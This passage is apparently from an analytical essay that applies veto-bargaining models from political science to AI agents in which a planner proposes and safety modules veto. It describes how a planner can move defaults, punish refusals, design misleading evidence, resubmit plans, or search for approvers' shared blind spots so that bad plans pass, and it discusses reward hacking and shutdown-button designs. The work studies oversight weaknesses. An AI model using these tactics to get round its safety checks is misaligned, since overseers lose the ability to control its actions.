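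A commenter also worried that the approach wouldn't extend to more detailed control, because each possible instruction would need its own subagent with a veto. If 1,000 subagents each independently vetoed 1 percent of actions, about 1 action in 23,000 would pass. Someone replied that subagents representing nearly identical shutdown times would have nearly identical preferences, so their vetoes would mostly overlap. The commenter was willing to accept this for shutdown times, but not for requests as different as baking a cake and building a power plant.

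Some objections were about actions outside the vote. Before anyone presses the button, the subagents might try to destroy each other to remove the other's veto. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the subagents negotiate instead, and list "subagent break out" as an unsolved problem. The agent might also lock the button away from people, because the button matters so much to both subagents. The reply to a related worry was that both subagents want an accurate reading of the button, but that doesn't help if nobody can reach it. Wentworth and Lorell say their design makes no attempt to keep the button working or the human operators alive.

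### When someone else may hold power next

Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, study a setter model with two dates. A proposal that passes at the first date becomes the default at the second. Between the two dates, an election may replace the proposer, the member with the veto, or both. A proposer that cares only about the present moves policy as far as the member will allow, but one that also cares about the second date may do better by moving policy less.

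Suppose the default is 2, the member's ideal point is 4 and the proposer's is 10. The proposer can offer 6, the most the member will accept, or only 4. The table shows the outcome at the second date for three cases.

| Who holds power at the second date | Outcome if the first offer was 6 | Outcome if the first offer was 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer at 10, member at 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Proposer at −10, member at 3 | 0 | 2 |
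| Proposer at 10, member at 3 | 6 | 4 |

A member at 7 is less satisfied with 4 than with 6, so it will concede more if today's proposer has held back. In the second row, an opponent takes over, and the further policy has moved from what the member at 3 wants, the further the opponent can move it the other way. The proposer therefore has a reason to offer 4 whether it expects a friendly pairing or a hostile one. In the last row, the proposer and the member want to move in opposite directions, so policy stays where it was set at the first date. A proposer that expects this gridlock should not hold back.

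The proposer gives up 2 units at the first date by holding back, so it will do so only if it cares enough about the second. Buisseret and Bernhardt find that the more weight a proposer puts on the future, the more it holds back. Conversely, an opponent of reform may propose more reform now than a reformer would, to prevent more drastic reform later, if reformers will probably hold both powers by then and the future matters enough.

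Two of their historical examples fit the model but don't test it. In 1969, the British Labour government tried to weaken the House of Lords and restrict the voting rights of hereditary peers. Left-wing Labour members who wanted to abolish the Lords helped defeat the attempt because their leader, Michael Foot, feared that reform would give the chamber more legitimacy and a longer life. In 1867, a Conservative government gave the vote to part of the working class, which one historian credits with postponing further reform for nearly 20 years.

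A member that looks ahead can end up worse off than one that doesn't. In the example, suppose everyone knows that the member at 7 will hold the veto at the second date. If the member at 4 refuses everything now, the outcomes are 2 and then 10, which are 2 and 6 units from its ideal point, for a total distance of 8. If it accepts 8, the outcome stays there because the next member won't go higher. That is 4 units away at both dates, for the same total, so it accepts. A short-sighted member would refuse anything above 6. The outcomes would then be, for instance, 6 and 8, for a total distance of 6. The member that looks ahead does worse because it can't commit to refusing 8.

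In a composite agent, the equivalent of an election would be an update that replaces a module. A planner that expects a more permissive safety module next month may have reason to postpone even a proposal that would pass today. This is an inference from Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, which is about governments.

### Rewards and punishments

A member who refuses a proposal can also lose something in a later vote. *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting* (Dahm and Glazer, 2015) models three legislators and a proposer who doesn't vote. In each of two periods, the proposer can propose to tax each legislator a third of a dollar and divide the dollar as he likes. Two votes pass a proposal. If it fails, nobody pays or receives anything.

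In the second period, the proposer gives two legislators 33 cents each and keeps 33 cents. Those two break even, and the third loses 33 cents. In the first period, he asks for the whole dollar and threatens to put anyone who votes no last in line for the second period's money. A legislator who expects the others to vote yes can't stop the tax by voting no. Voting yes gives her a two-thirds chance of getting 33 cents later, which is worth 22 cents on average. All three therefore vote yes, and each expects to lose 44 cents over both periods, although they would have lost nothing if both proposals had failed.

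The threat is credible because the proposer loses nothing by carrying it out, since he needs two votes and doesn't care whose they are. Even a small chance of exclusion is enough when no single vote decides the outcome. Dahm and Glazer use this to explain why Joseph Cannon, Speaker of the US House from 1903 to 1911, had a reputation for punishing opponents although a study of his committee appointments found no consistent pattern of punishment. If each legislator expects her own vote to be decisive, the proposer has to pay for support. When the future matters as much as the present, he must give each legislator about 17 cents in the first period, and he keeps half the dollar.

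Secret ballots don't necessarily help. If some legislators may lose their seats between the periods, the proposer can threaten to favor the newcomers unless the first vote is unanimous. If the game may continue for many periods, legislators can do better by agreeing to refuse exploitative proposals and punish any colleague who accepts one. But the game also has equilibria in which they give in every time.

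A unanimity rule in the second period removes the threat, because the proposer needs every vote and can't exclude anyone. Dahm and Glazer point out that the proposer can restore the threat if he controls something else members want, such as committee seats or invitations to the White House. By analogy, a planner module might control computing time or the order in which it handles other modules' requests. With a default of 2, the member at 4 normally refuses anything above 6. If refusing also meant losing a benefit worth 2 units, it would accept proposals as high as 8. A benefit worth 4 units would raise that limit to 10, the same as if the planner had moved the default to −2.

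This proposer is weaker if the first period's policy stays in force unless the legislators approve a change. If they gave him the whole dollar at first, he would have no reason to propose anything different later, so they could not rely on his promise of future rewards. They would refuse, and he could do no better than offer two of them enough to break even. He would therefore rather have spending lapse every year than continue automatically.

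### Defaults that are hard to move

A proposer can't easily move a default if someone else sets it and its consequences don't depend on what the proposer did beforehand. Oregon's school boards, for instance, couldn't change their 1916 budgets. Software can sometimes offer similar protection. If an agent that edits documents restores the last approved version after every refusal, any edits it made without approval disappear. But a household robot can't undo the water damage to the floorboards, so a default of "do nothing" fixes what the robot does after a refusal but not what state the house will be in.

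A member could instead keep comparing proposals with the default that held before the proposer acted. If that default was 2, the member would refuse anything above 6, even after the default fell to −2. A proposer that knew this would offer 6, which it much prefers to −2. But this is risky for the member, because the default may have fallen for reasons nobody controls. If the best option still available is 8, the member will refuse it and end up with −2, which is further from its ideal point.

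Fixed rules can also stop working as the world changes. Callander and Martin (2016), in *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, give the example of traffic rules that predated the car. When cars spread in the early twentieth century, thousands of children died in collisions, and everyone agreed that the rules had to change. The new rules favored drivers over pedestrians, reflecting the balance of political power at the time.

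In this model, a policy loses quality over time unless a new law restores it, and lower quality hurts the proposer and the voter equally. Suppose a policy starts at 4, the member's ideal point, and loses 4 points of quality every round. The member's loss is the square of the policy's distance from 4, plus any lost quality. A proposal that only restored the quality would be better for both sides than letting the policy decay. But the proposer can restore the quality and also move the policy toward 10, as long as the member is no worse off than if it refused.

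| Votes so far | Policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 9 | 10 |

Without decay, the policy would stay at 4, but with decay the proposer gets its ideal point after nine votes. The quality never falls in this example because each vote restores it in time, so an observer would see the member giving way for no apparent reason.

Callander and Martin show that when each lost point of quality hurts the voter by the same amount, a voter who looks ahead concedes at the same pace as a short-sighted one. The voter could threaten to hold out, which would hurt the proposer too. But after enough decay, the voter would rather accept the proposer's ideal point than let quality fall further. Both sides know this, so the threat fails from the start. Callander and Martin also find that some lasting deals would leave both sides better off, but neither side can commit to keeping one.

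The proposer's advantage depends on keeping its position after a refusal. Callander and Martin (2025), in *Policy Decay and Political Competition*, add an opposition that can block a repair and may then take over the right to propose, because voters blame the party in charge. When the decay is small, the proposer now moves policy toward the opposition's ideal point to avoid losing power. When the decay is large, the proposer still moves policy toward its own ideal point, and on average the right to propose remains valuable. The opposition is most likely to block a repair when policy is already close to what it wants and has decayed little.

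The main illustration is the 2024 US border security bill, which contained large concessions to Republicans. Republican senators blocked it after Donald Trump argued that passing it would help Joe Biden in the election. A planner module that stays in charge no matter how many proposals the other modules refuse has no such reason to make concessions.

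## What if the proposer does not know what the members will accept?

Suppose members still know their own preferences and can judge every proposal, but the proposer can only guess what they will accept. Asking for too much then risks a refusal, so the proposer has a reason to make concessions.

### A member at 2 or 4

The default is 0, the proposer's ideal point is 10, and the only member's ideal point is either 2 or 4. A member at 2 accepts anything from 0 to 4, and a member at 4 accepts anything from 0 to 8. An offer of 4 therefore always passes, while an offer of 8 passes only with a member at 4.

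Each side's loss is the distance between the outcome and its ideal point. Offering 4 gives the proposer a certain loss of 6. Offering 8 gives it a loss of 2 if the member accepts and 10 if the member refuses. If p is the chance that the member is at 4, the expected loss from offering 8 is 10 − 8p, which is below 6 whenever p is above one half.

| Chance that the member is at 4 | Expected loss from offering 4 | Expected loss from offering 8 | Best offer | Chance of refusal |
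|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | 6.8 | 4 | None |
| 60% | 6 | 5.2 | 8 | 40% |

When the chance is 40 percent, a member whose ideal point is 4 gets exactly that, because the proposer guards against the possibility that the member is stricter. A proposer that knew the member's ideal point would have gotten 8. When the chance is 60 percent, the member loses this protection and the outcome is 8, which is no better for the member than the default.

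A member at 2 refuses the offer of 8 and keeps the default. Both it and the proposer would have preferred an outcome of 2 to the default, so the proposer's ignorance can also prevent a deal that benefits both. Cameron and McCarty use an example of this kind to explain why vetoes happen, and they predict more vetoes when the two sides' ideal points are further apart. If the proposer's ideal point were 6, it would gamble only if the chance of facing a member at 2 were below one third. If its ideal point were 4, it would have no reason to gamble.

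### Letting the member choose from a menu

The proposer could instead offer several options and let the member pick one or keep the default. Search committees do this when they put forward several candidates, and so does Congress when it authorizes spending up to a limit. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden's *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* shows when a menu works better than a single offer.

In the example, a menu doesn't help if the proposer's loss equals distance. But suppose the loss is the square of the distance, so that large misses count disproportionately, and there is a 70 percent chance that the member is at 4. The proposer can offer a choice between 2 and 6. A member at 4 is equally far from both, and the figures in the table rest on the assumption that it picks 6.

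| Proposal | Outcome with a member at 2 | Outcome with a member at 4 | Proposer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 36 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 32.8 |
| Choice of 2 or 6 | 2 | 6 | 30.4 |

If the proposer could make only one offer, it would choose 8. The menu is better for everyone because a member at 2 gets its ideal point instead of the default, a member at 4 gets 6 instead of 8, and the proposer no longer risks ending at 0.

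The same comparison works when the member's ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 and the proposer's losses are still squared.

| What the proposer does | Outcome with a member at 3 | Chance of refusal | Proposer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes its best single offer, about 6.7 | 0 | One third | 40.7 |
| Lets the member choose anything from 0 to 10 | 3 | None | 33.3 |
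| Knows the ideal point and offers the most the member will accept, up to 10 | 6 | None | 16.7 |

Under "full delegation", the proposer lets the member choose any option from the default to the proposer's ideal point. This is the proposer's best menu whenever ideal points close to the default are at least as common as those further away. Suppose the proposer removed every option between 4 and 6. A member whose ideal point is 4.5 would then choose 4, and one whose ideal point is 5.5 would choose 6. If members like the first are at least as common as members like the second, the average outcome doesn't rise and outcomes become more spread out, so a proposer that dislikes risk is worse off.

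At the other extreme, the proposer does best by offering only its own ideal point, for instance when its loss equals the distance between the outcome and that point, and the member's possible ideal points become steadily more likely toward 10. If the proposer's beliefs about the member's ideal point follow a bell curve, the best menu usually has a minimum. With a minimum of 6, a member whose ideal point is between 3 and 6 would choose 6, one above 6 would choose its ideal point, and one below 3 would refuse.

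Members also tend to gain from such a menu. Under fairly mild conditions, a proposer that can offer a range will set the minimum below the single offer it would otherwise make, so every member does at least as well as it would with the single offer.

A member that is more likely to agree with the proposer gets a narrower menu, because the risk of a refusal is lower. By contrast, a manager who delegates to an expert usually gives more freedom to someone who shares her goals. The menu also narrows as the proposer becomes more certain of the member's preferences. In one calculation from *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, rescaled to this example, the proposer's estimate of the member's ideal point is a bell curve centered on 4.5. As the curve narrows, the menu's minimum rises toward 9, the offer that a member known to be at 4.5 would get.

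### Why the proposer can't just ask

A member at 4 prefers an offer of 4 to an offer of 8, so if the proposer asked, the member would claim to be at 2 to get the lower offer. Talk helps only if some possible members nearly agree with the proposer. A member at 9, for example, prefers 10 to 4 and has no reason to misstate its position. Steven Matthews showed in 1989 that talk can separate members like this one from the rest, but can't distinguish among the rest.

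Proof can help members more than talk can. In *From Design to Disclosure*, a member can prove that its ideal point lies within some range without revealing exactly where. Suppose again that ideal points are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A member that proves it is at 4 gets an offer of 8. If every member between 3 and 6 proves only that it is in that range, the proposer offers 6, the most that all of them would accept. But if the proposer assumes the worst about any member that holds something back, members may have to reveal everything and end up worse off than if they could prove nothing.

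### Trying again after a refusal

A second chance to make an offer matters only when the proposer does not know the member's preferences, because it can then learn from a refusal. The member can exploit this.

In the example of the member at 2 or 4, the proposer takes a refusal of 8 to mean that the member is at 2, and then offers 4. A member at 4 can foresee this, so it refuses 8 and waits for 4, the offer it likes best. It would refuse even 7, which it prefers to the default. Cameron and McCarty call this a strategic veto. If waiting has almost no downside, the proposer gets only 4, even if it was nearly certain from the start that the member was at 4.

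Ronald Coase described the same problem in 1972 for a monopolist selling a durable good. Buyers who expect a price cut wait for it, so the monopolist has to compete with its own future prices.

The risk that talks will end makes waiting less attractive. In an example that Cameron and McCarty use, rescaled here, the member's preferred outcome is either 2.5 or 6, and the proposer first offers 10 and then 5. A member at 6 prefers 5 to 10, but prefers either offer to the default of 0. It therefore accepts 10 only if a refusal has at least a 60 percent chance of ending the talks. Models of this kind predict that presidents veto important bills more often than minor ones, because important bills are more likely to come back after a veto. By analogy, a module that looks ahead could hold out with little risk in a system that always lets the planner resubmit.

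In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023) show how a proposer can avoid softening by what they call leapfrogging. Suppose the member is at 4 or 6, with an 85 percent chance that it is at 6, and the proposer's loss again equals distance. A member at 4 accepts offers up to 8, and a member at 6 would accept 10. If the proposer starts at 10 and softens to 8, a member at 6 waits for the 8. A leapfrogging proposer first offers about 2, then offers 10 if the member refuses.

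| Approach | Outcome with a member at 4 | Outcome with a member at 6 | Proposer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 10 and soften to 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Make one final offer of 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Offer 2, then 10 | 2 | 10 | 1.2 |

A member at 4 accepts 2, because after a refusal it would get only offers of 10, which it likes less than the default. A member at 6 is as far from 2 as from 10, so it is willing to refuse 2 and wait for 10. The exact first offer is slightly below 2, to make up for the delay. After a refusal, the proposer concludes that the member is at 6 and has no reason to offer less than 10, because a member at 6 will accept 10.

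The order of the offers matters because if the proposer offered 10 first and the member refused, the proposer would think the member was at 4 and would rather offer 8 than 2. A monopolist can't leapfrog, because every buyer would take the low price. Leapfrogging works on votes because a member can find an offer too low as well as too high.

When members' ideal points are spread along a range, the proposer can use a leapfrogging strategy that starts by offering the default. Members that want little change accept, and the proposer then makes lower and lower offers until it reaches a minimum. If both sides are patient, this gets the proposer nearly as much as it could get by committing to a plan in advance.

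Ali and colleagues also find equilibria in which the proposer softens so quickly that members get close to their ideal points. The model does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. That depends on what each side expects of the other, and under unfavorable expectations the proposer can do worse than with one final offer. When full delegation is already the proposer's best menu, as in the example with ideal points from 0 to 10, every equilibrium between patient players gives the proposer about the same loss. In that example the loss is about 33.3, compared with 40.7 from one final offer.

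### How the voting rule changes the value of a second offer

Evdokimov (2022), in *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining*, studies a proposer with two attempts. A proposer that softens its offer after a rejection doesn't always lose its whole advantage. If the proposer knows only that the member is at 2 or 5, its second offer will be 4. A member at 5 likes 4 and 6 equally, so it accepts a first offer of 6. With a 30 percent chance that the member is at 5, the second attempt cuts the proposer's expected loss from 6 to 5.4. With a 70 percent chance, a single final offer of 10 would have an expected loss of 3, but the loss rises to 4.6 when the member knows that a softer offer will follow.

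When the proposer doesn't know what the members will accept, requiring more votes can help it. This never happens when it knows their preferences and makes one offer. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (Evdokimov, 2024) shows this for voters who all want more in good conditions than in bad ones, and who know more about the conditions than the proposer does. Suppose the best-informed voter most wants 5 in good conditions, and the second offer is 4, the most that can pass in bad conditions. This voter will accept a first offer of 6, which is as close to 5 as 4 is. Now suppose the rule also requires the vote of someone stricter, who accepts at most 3 in bad conditions but at least 7 in good ones. The second offer falls to 3, so the best-informed voter will accept a first offer of 7. If good conditions are more likely than bad, the proposer gains on average from needing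 the extra vote.

Voters may also be unable to use what they know to get a better offer. Suppose two voters are equally well informed, both know that conditions are good, and the proposal needs both votes. If both refused, the proposer would think conditions were bad and improve its offer. But if only one refuses, the two votes contradict each other, so the proposer learns nothing and repeats the same offer. Neither voter gains by refusing alone, so in the best case for the proposer, it does as well as if it knew the conditions.

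This trap depends on the proposer seeing how each member voted. In a majority-rule version of the model by Ali and colleagues, the proposer sees only whether a proposal passed, and the committee can behave like a single member with the median voter's preferences. A log showing the planner which module refused might therefore weaken the modules, though this is an inference, since both models are about committees of people.

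School budgets offer a possible test. New York holds about 750 school budget votes a year, and a district whose budget fails can hold a second vote. Between 2015 and 2019, voters rejected 0.7 to 2.4 percent of first proposals each year and 16.7 to 33.3 percent of revised ones. In New Jersey, a contingency plan takes effect after one defeat. Evdokimov suggests that New York's average budgets could therefore be higher, and that states requiring a 60 percent majority could have higher budgets than states requiring a simple majority. Both predictions come from the model, not from budget data.

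### When the planner can predict the approvers

A planner can learn what a software module will accept more easily than a proposer can learn what a legislator will accept, because the planner may be able to inspect the module, share weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior) with it, or train on its past decisions.

A planner can learn a lot about a module's limit even from yes-or-no answers. Suppose the most the module will accept is between 0 and 20, and the planner can test draft proposals on a copy of it. Each test can halve the range, so ten tests narrow it to about 0.02. In the example with ideal points from 0 to 10, a planner that knew the limit could cut its expected loss from 33.3 to 16.7, and a module whose ideal point is 3 would get 6 instead of 3.

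Research on related questions suggests that a planner could predict what the other modules will accept, though none of it tests a planner facing modules with vetoes. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) finds that it is easy to predict the average score a reward model will give a language model's responses to a given prompt. But a planner needs more than an average score, because it has to know whether a particular plan will pass.

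A proposer may need only a small record of past decisions. *Project Submission Games in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) models people who propose projects for a public vote on how to spend a budget. Under one common voting rule, proposers who saw only a sample of the ballots did as well as those who saw them all in the vast majority of cases. Even with a 1 percent sample, choosing projects strategically was almost always at least as good as submitting everything. No voter in these games holds a veto, so applying the result to modules that do is an inference.

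A planner that can inspect an approver's internal workings might learn more than the votes reveal. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), which examines language models that grade other models' answers, cites earlier work that read relevant information from such models' internal representations. But a judge's vote can differ from what it represents internally. In one test, the verdicts of 50 judges matched human preferences only 45.6 percent of the time, which is below chance. A planner that guessed a judge's votes from human preferences could therefore often be wrong, and would do better to study the judge's own decisions.

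Sharing weights doesn't guarantee good predictions either. In Ali's bargaining experiment, the proposer made many offers that another copy of the same model vetoed.

A member that expects the proposer to learn from its votes can try to mislead it. Cameron and McCarty describe a model in which a president vetoes an acceptable bill to look tougher in later negotiations. Congress may anticipate this and make concessions early in the president's term. A module that only compares each proposal with the default never bluffs, so the proposer can treat each of its votes as showing which of the two it prefers.

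## What if members depend on the proposer to judge its proposals?

The earlier sections assume that members know how each proposal would affect them. But a safety module may have only the planner's description of a plan, and a language model that reviews another model's work sees only what that model submits. Such a member can still veto any proposal, but it may not know which ones it should veto.

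### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish "formal authority", the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over a company's directors. Top executives may dominate the directors, and in turn often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

In the paper's model, a superior and a subordinate face at least three projects that look alike at first. Each person can study the projects, and learns either every payoff or nothing. If the superior learns the payoffs, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate learns them, he recommends his own favorite. She approves it because she expects to gain from it on average, while a project she picked blindly could be very bad.

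Suppose the superior's favorite project is worth 10 to her, the subordinate's favorite is worth 6 to her on average, and the subordinate's study succeeds 80 percent of the time.

| Chance that the superior learns the payoffs | She picks the project | He picks the project | No project | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 32% | 8% | 7.9 |
| 20% | 20% | 64% | 16% | 5.8 |
| 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 4.8 |

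The superior has the same right to overrule her subordinate in every row, but he makes more of the decisions as she learns less. Aghion and Tirole list several reasons why she might learn little. She may be responsible for too many activities, or the decision may be urgent. For example, external members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they wait for the finished document before getting involved. A subordinate whose aims differ greatly from hers may also tell her less because he worries about how she would use the information.

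The more closely a superior studies the projects, the less reason her subordinate has to look for good ones, because he benefits from his effort only when she doesn't overrule him.

A member with only a veto is weaker than this superior, because it can't replace the proposal with its own favorite. In the example, the subordinate's favorite always gives the superior some gain, so she would never veto it. With only a veto, she would gain 4.8 on average in every row, however much she learned. Knowledge helps such a member only when some proposals would leave it worse off than the default.

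When several members hold vetoes, each may also learn less about a proposal than a single veto holder would. Aghion and Tirole note that a superior has less reason to intervene when she shares the benefit with others. By analogy, a cost module that expects the safety module to examine a plan closely might not examine it at all.

### Choosing the evidence

An uninformed member may refuse a proposal that it would accept if it knew more, so the proposer has a reason to provide evidence. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) extends the setter model to let the proposer do this. Neither side knows the member's ideal point at first, because it depends on facts that nobody has checked. The proposer chooses a test, and the member sees the result before it votes.

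The member's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and its ideal point, θ. With a default of 0, the member accepts an offer p if p is no more than twice the average of θ, given what it knows. Its average loss is the average of θ² if it refuses and the average of (p − θ)² if it accepts. Accepting therefore lowers the average loss by 2p times the average of θ, minus p², which is positive as long as p is less than twice the average of θ.

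Suppose a planner wants to raise a robot's driving speed by 10 units. The safety module's ideal change is an increase of 8 on a dry floor and a decrease of 4 on a damp one. Since 30% of floors are dry, its ideal change averages −0.4, so without evidence about the floor it refuses any increase.

With an accurate moisture test, the module would accept the increase of 10 on the 30 dry floors, since it would accept anything up to 16. The planner can do better with a less accurate test, such as a camera angle that makes all 30 dry floors and 10 of the 70 damp ones look dry. The module's average ideal point for the 40 floors that look dry is then (30 × 8 − 10 × 4) / 40 = 5, so it accepts an increase of up to 10 on all of them.

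| Evidence | Approvals on 30 dry floors | Approvals on 70 damp floors | Module's total gain over the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate test | 30 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Test chosen by the planner | 30 | 10 | 0 |

The module gains 60 points on each dry floor and loses 180 on each damp one. With the planner's test, these gains and losses cancel, so the planner gets the whole benefit of the change, as it often does in the basic setter model. The module in this example isn't deceived, because it knows that a quarter of the floors that look dry are damp. But it can't tell which ones, and it does no better by refusing.

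The calculation assumes that the planner's loss equals distance. A planner with squared losses would accept a smaller increase in exchange for fewer refusals. It would propose about 7 and choose a test that about 18 of the damp floors pass.

Partial evidence helps the proposer only if the two sides are likely enough to disagree. In one of the paper's examples, rescaled here, the proposer's ideal point is 10, both sides have squared losses, and the member's ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10.

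| What the member learns before voting | Proposer's best offer | Chance of a change | Proposer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None passes | 0 | 100 |
| Its exact ideal point, which the proposer doesn't see | 6.7 | One third | 70.4 |
| Its exact ideal point, which the proposer also sees | Twice the ideal point, up to 10 | One half | 58.3 |
| Only whether its ideal point is above −3.3 | 6.7 | Two thirds | 40.7 |

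The offer is the same in the second and fourth rows, but the less informative test doubles its chance of passing. Some members with ideal points below zero accept it because they know only that their ideal point is between −3.3 and 10. If the lowest possible ideal point were −2 instead of −10, the proposer would do best to provide no evidence. It could offer 8, and the member would always accept.

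Revealing bad news does the proposer little harm when the member would refuse anyway, because the outcome never falls below the default. Revealing the worst cases also raises the member's average ideal point across the remaining cases. If the member's ideal point is never below the default, the proposer loses this advantage and has no reason to reveal anything.

That last result depends on squared losses. If the member's loss is the distance between the outcome and its ideal point, evidence can help the proposer even when both sides want an increase. Suppose the member's ideal point is 2 with a 90 percent chance and 6 with a 10 percent chance. Without evidence, it accepts at most 4.5. The proposer can choose a test that gives a favorable result 40 percent of the time. After a favorable result, the chance that the ideal point is 6 rises to 25 percent, and the member accepts 6. After an unfavorable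 result, the member knows its ideal point is 2 and accepts 4. The average outcome rises from 4.5 to 4.8.

Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier models underestimate the proposer's power because they leave out persuasion. Their conclusion requires the proposer to commit to a test before knowing its result and to report that result truthfully. If the proposer already knew the facts and could say anything, the member would ignore it, because the proposer wants a higher outcome whatever the facts are. A planner that builds the sensors or writes the summaries for the other modules may be committed in this way, because its choice of camera angle applies to every floor. This is an inference from a model about legislatures and lobbyists.

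### Searching for an approver's mistakes

A member that examines each proposal on its own still makes mistakes, and a proposer with many options can find proposals it wrongly accepts. Suppose a safety module wrongly passes 1 percent of bad plans. If the planner searches 100 bad plans, and the module's mistakes on them are independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 500 plans, it is about 99 percent.

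If a module with a veto has an error rate of 1 percent, that rate describes plans picked at random, but the planner chooses which plans to propose. Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans, 20 good and 980 bad, and the module approves all the good ones and about 10 of the bad ones. If the planner picked one of these 30 plans at random, the plan would be good two times out of three. But if the planner gains most from one of the 10 bad plans, it will propose that plan every time, and the module will approve it.

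A planner can do this without trying to fool anyone. If fast plans tend to be dangerous, a planner that ranks its plans by speed and drops the ones the module would refuse is in effect searching for the module's mistakes. It needs a way to find out which plans would pass, such as running a copy of the module or submitting one plan after another until the module approves something. If the module's verdicts vary at random, as a language model's can, the planner could even get a bad plan approved by submitting it 100 times.

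*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this effect to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest-scoring option is often the one the evaluator most overrated, just as the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

An evaluator's errors do harm only if they favor the options the search would pick. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator that adds the same amount to every score. It still ranks the options correctly, so the highest-scoring option is the best one, however many there are. But a constant error can still matter for a member with a veto. If the member overrates every proposal by 1 point but scores the default correctly, it will accept plans that leave it up to 1 point worse off.

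### Adding approvers that make the same mistakes

If several approvers must all agree, a bad plan passes only when all of them are wrong. Two approvers that each pass 1 percent of bad plans, and err independently, would together pass 1 in 10,000, and three would pass 1 in a million. To get back to a 63 percent chance that a bad plan passes, the planner would have to search 10,000 plans with two approvers and a million with three.

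The results change if the approvers share a blind spot. In the table's "shared" columns, half of the bad plans that get past one approver get past all of them, and the approvers' other mistakes are independent.

| Approvers | 100 plans, independent | 100 plans, shared | 500 plans, independent | 500 plans, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 1% | 40% | 5% | 92% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 39% | 0.05% | 92% |

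If the approvers share a blind spot, a second approver helps somewhat and a third hardly helps at all. Adding more would not bring the chance below 39 percent for 100 plans.

Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models from different companies. The study also found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it makes the same mistake itself. A planner and an approver built on similar models could therefore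 share a blind spot before the planner starts searching.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. On the 319 pairs where all nine models gave the same label, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time, while independent judges who all agreed would almost never be wrong.

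Kohli expresses this as a number of votes using a formula from survey statistics. A panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The items were hard, and people often disagreed on them, but this difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

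In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that weaker judges were somewhat more independent than stronger ones. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two styles of prompt each, were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time on one dataset, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for how hard the small models found each item left their correlation almost unchanged.

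On that dataset, adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. The average error correlation was 0.44 among the leading models but only 0.07 between a leading model and a small one. The top three models alone still had the most accurate majority vote.

The effective number of votes measures how much averaging reduces error, and it doesn't translate directly into the protection that vetoes give. Under a unanimity rule, protection depends on how often every approver passes the same bad plan. A weaker approver with different blind spots may therefore add more protection than another strong one, though it would probably also reject more good plans. None of these studies tested approvers with vetoes, or a proposer that looked for mistakes the approvers share.

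### Training against an evaluator

If training rewards a planner for plans that an evaluator likes, the planner can learn to produce such plans without searching for them when it makes a proposal. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this with reward models, which are models trained to score a language model's answers. They trained the reward models on the judgments of a fixed "gold" model that stood in for human opinion, then optimized answers to score well with the reward models. The reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The gap between the two scores grew predictably with the amount of optimization. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats these results as an established scaling law.

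Khalaf and colleagues later studied when this decline happens in methods that draw many answers and keep the highest-scoring one. They proved that, for a broad class of such methods, true quality can change direction at most once as the search grows. It may keep improving, keep getting worse, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They tested this with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, scored by small evaluators they trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. When quality rose and then fell, they could find the best stopping point if they had a sample of true scores.

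In another of their tests, the evaluator was accurate for 95 percent of 60,000 answers and wrong only about the 5 percent it scored highest. Once the search covered about 50 answers, always taking the highest-scoring one gave noticeably worse results than choosing with some randomness. The randomness raised true quality by about 10 percent.

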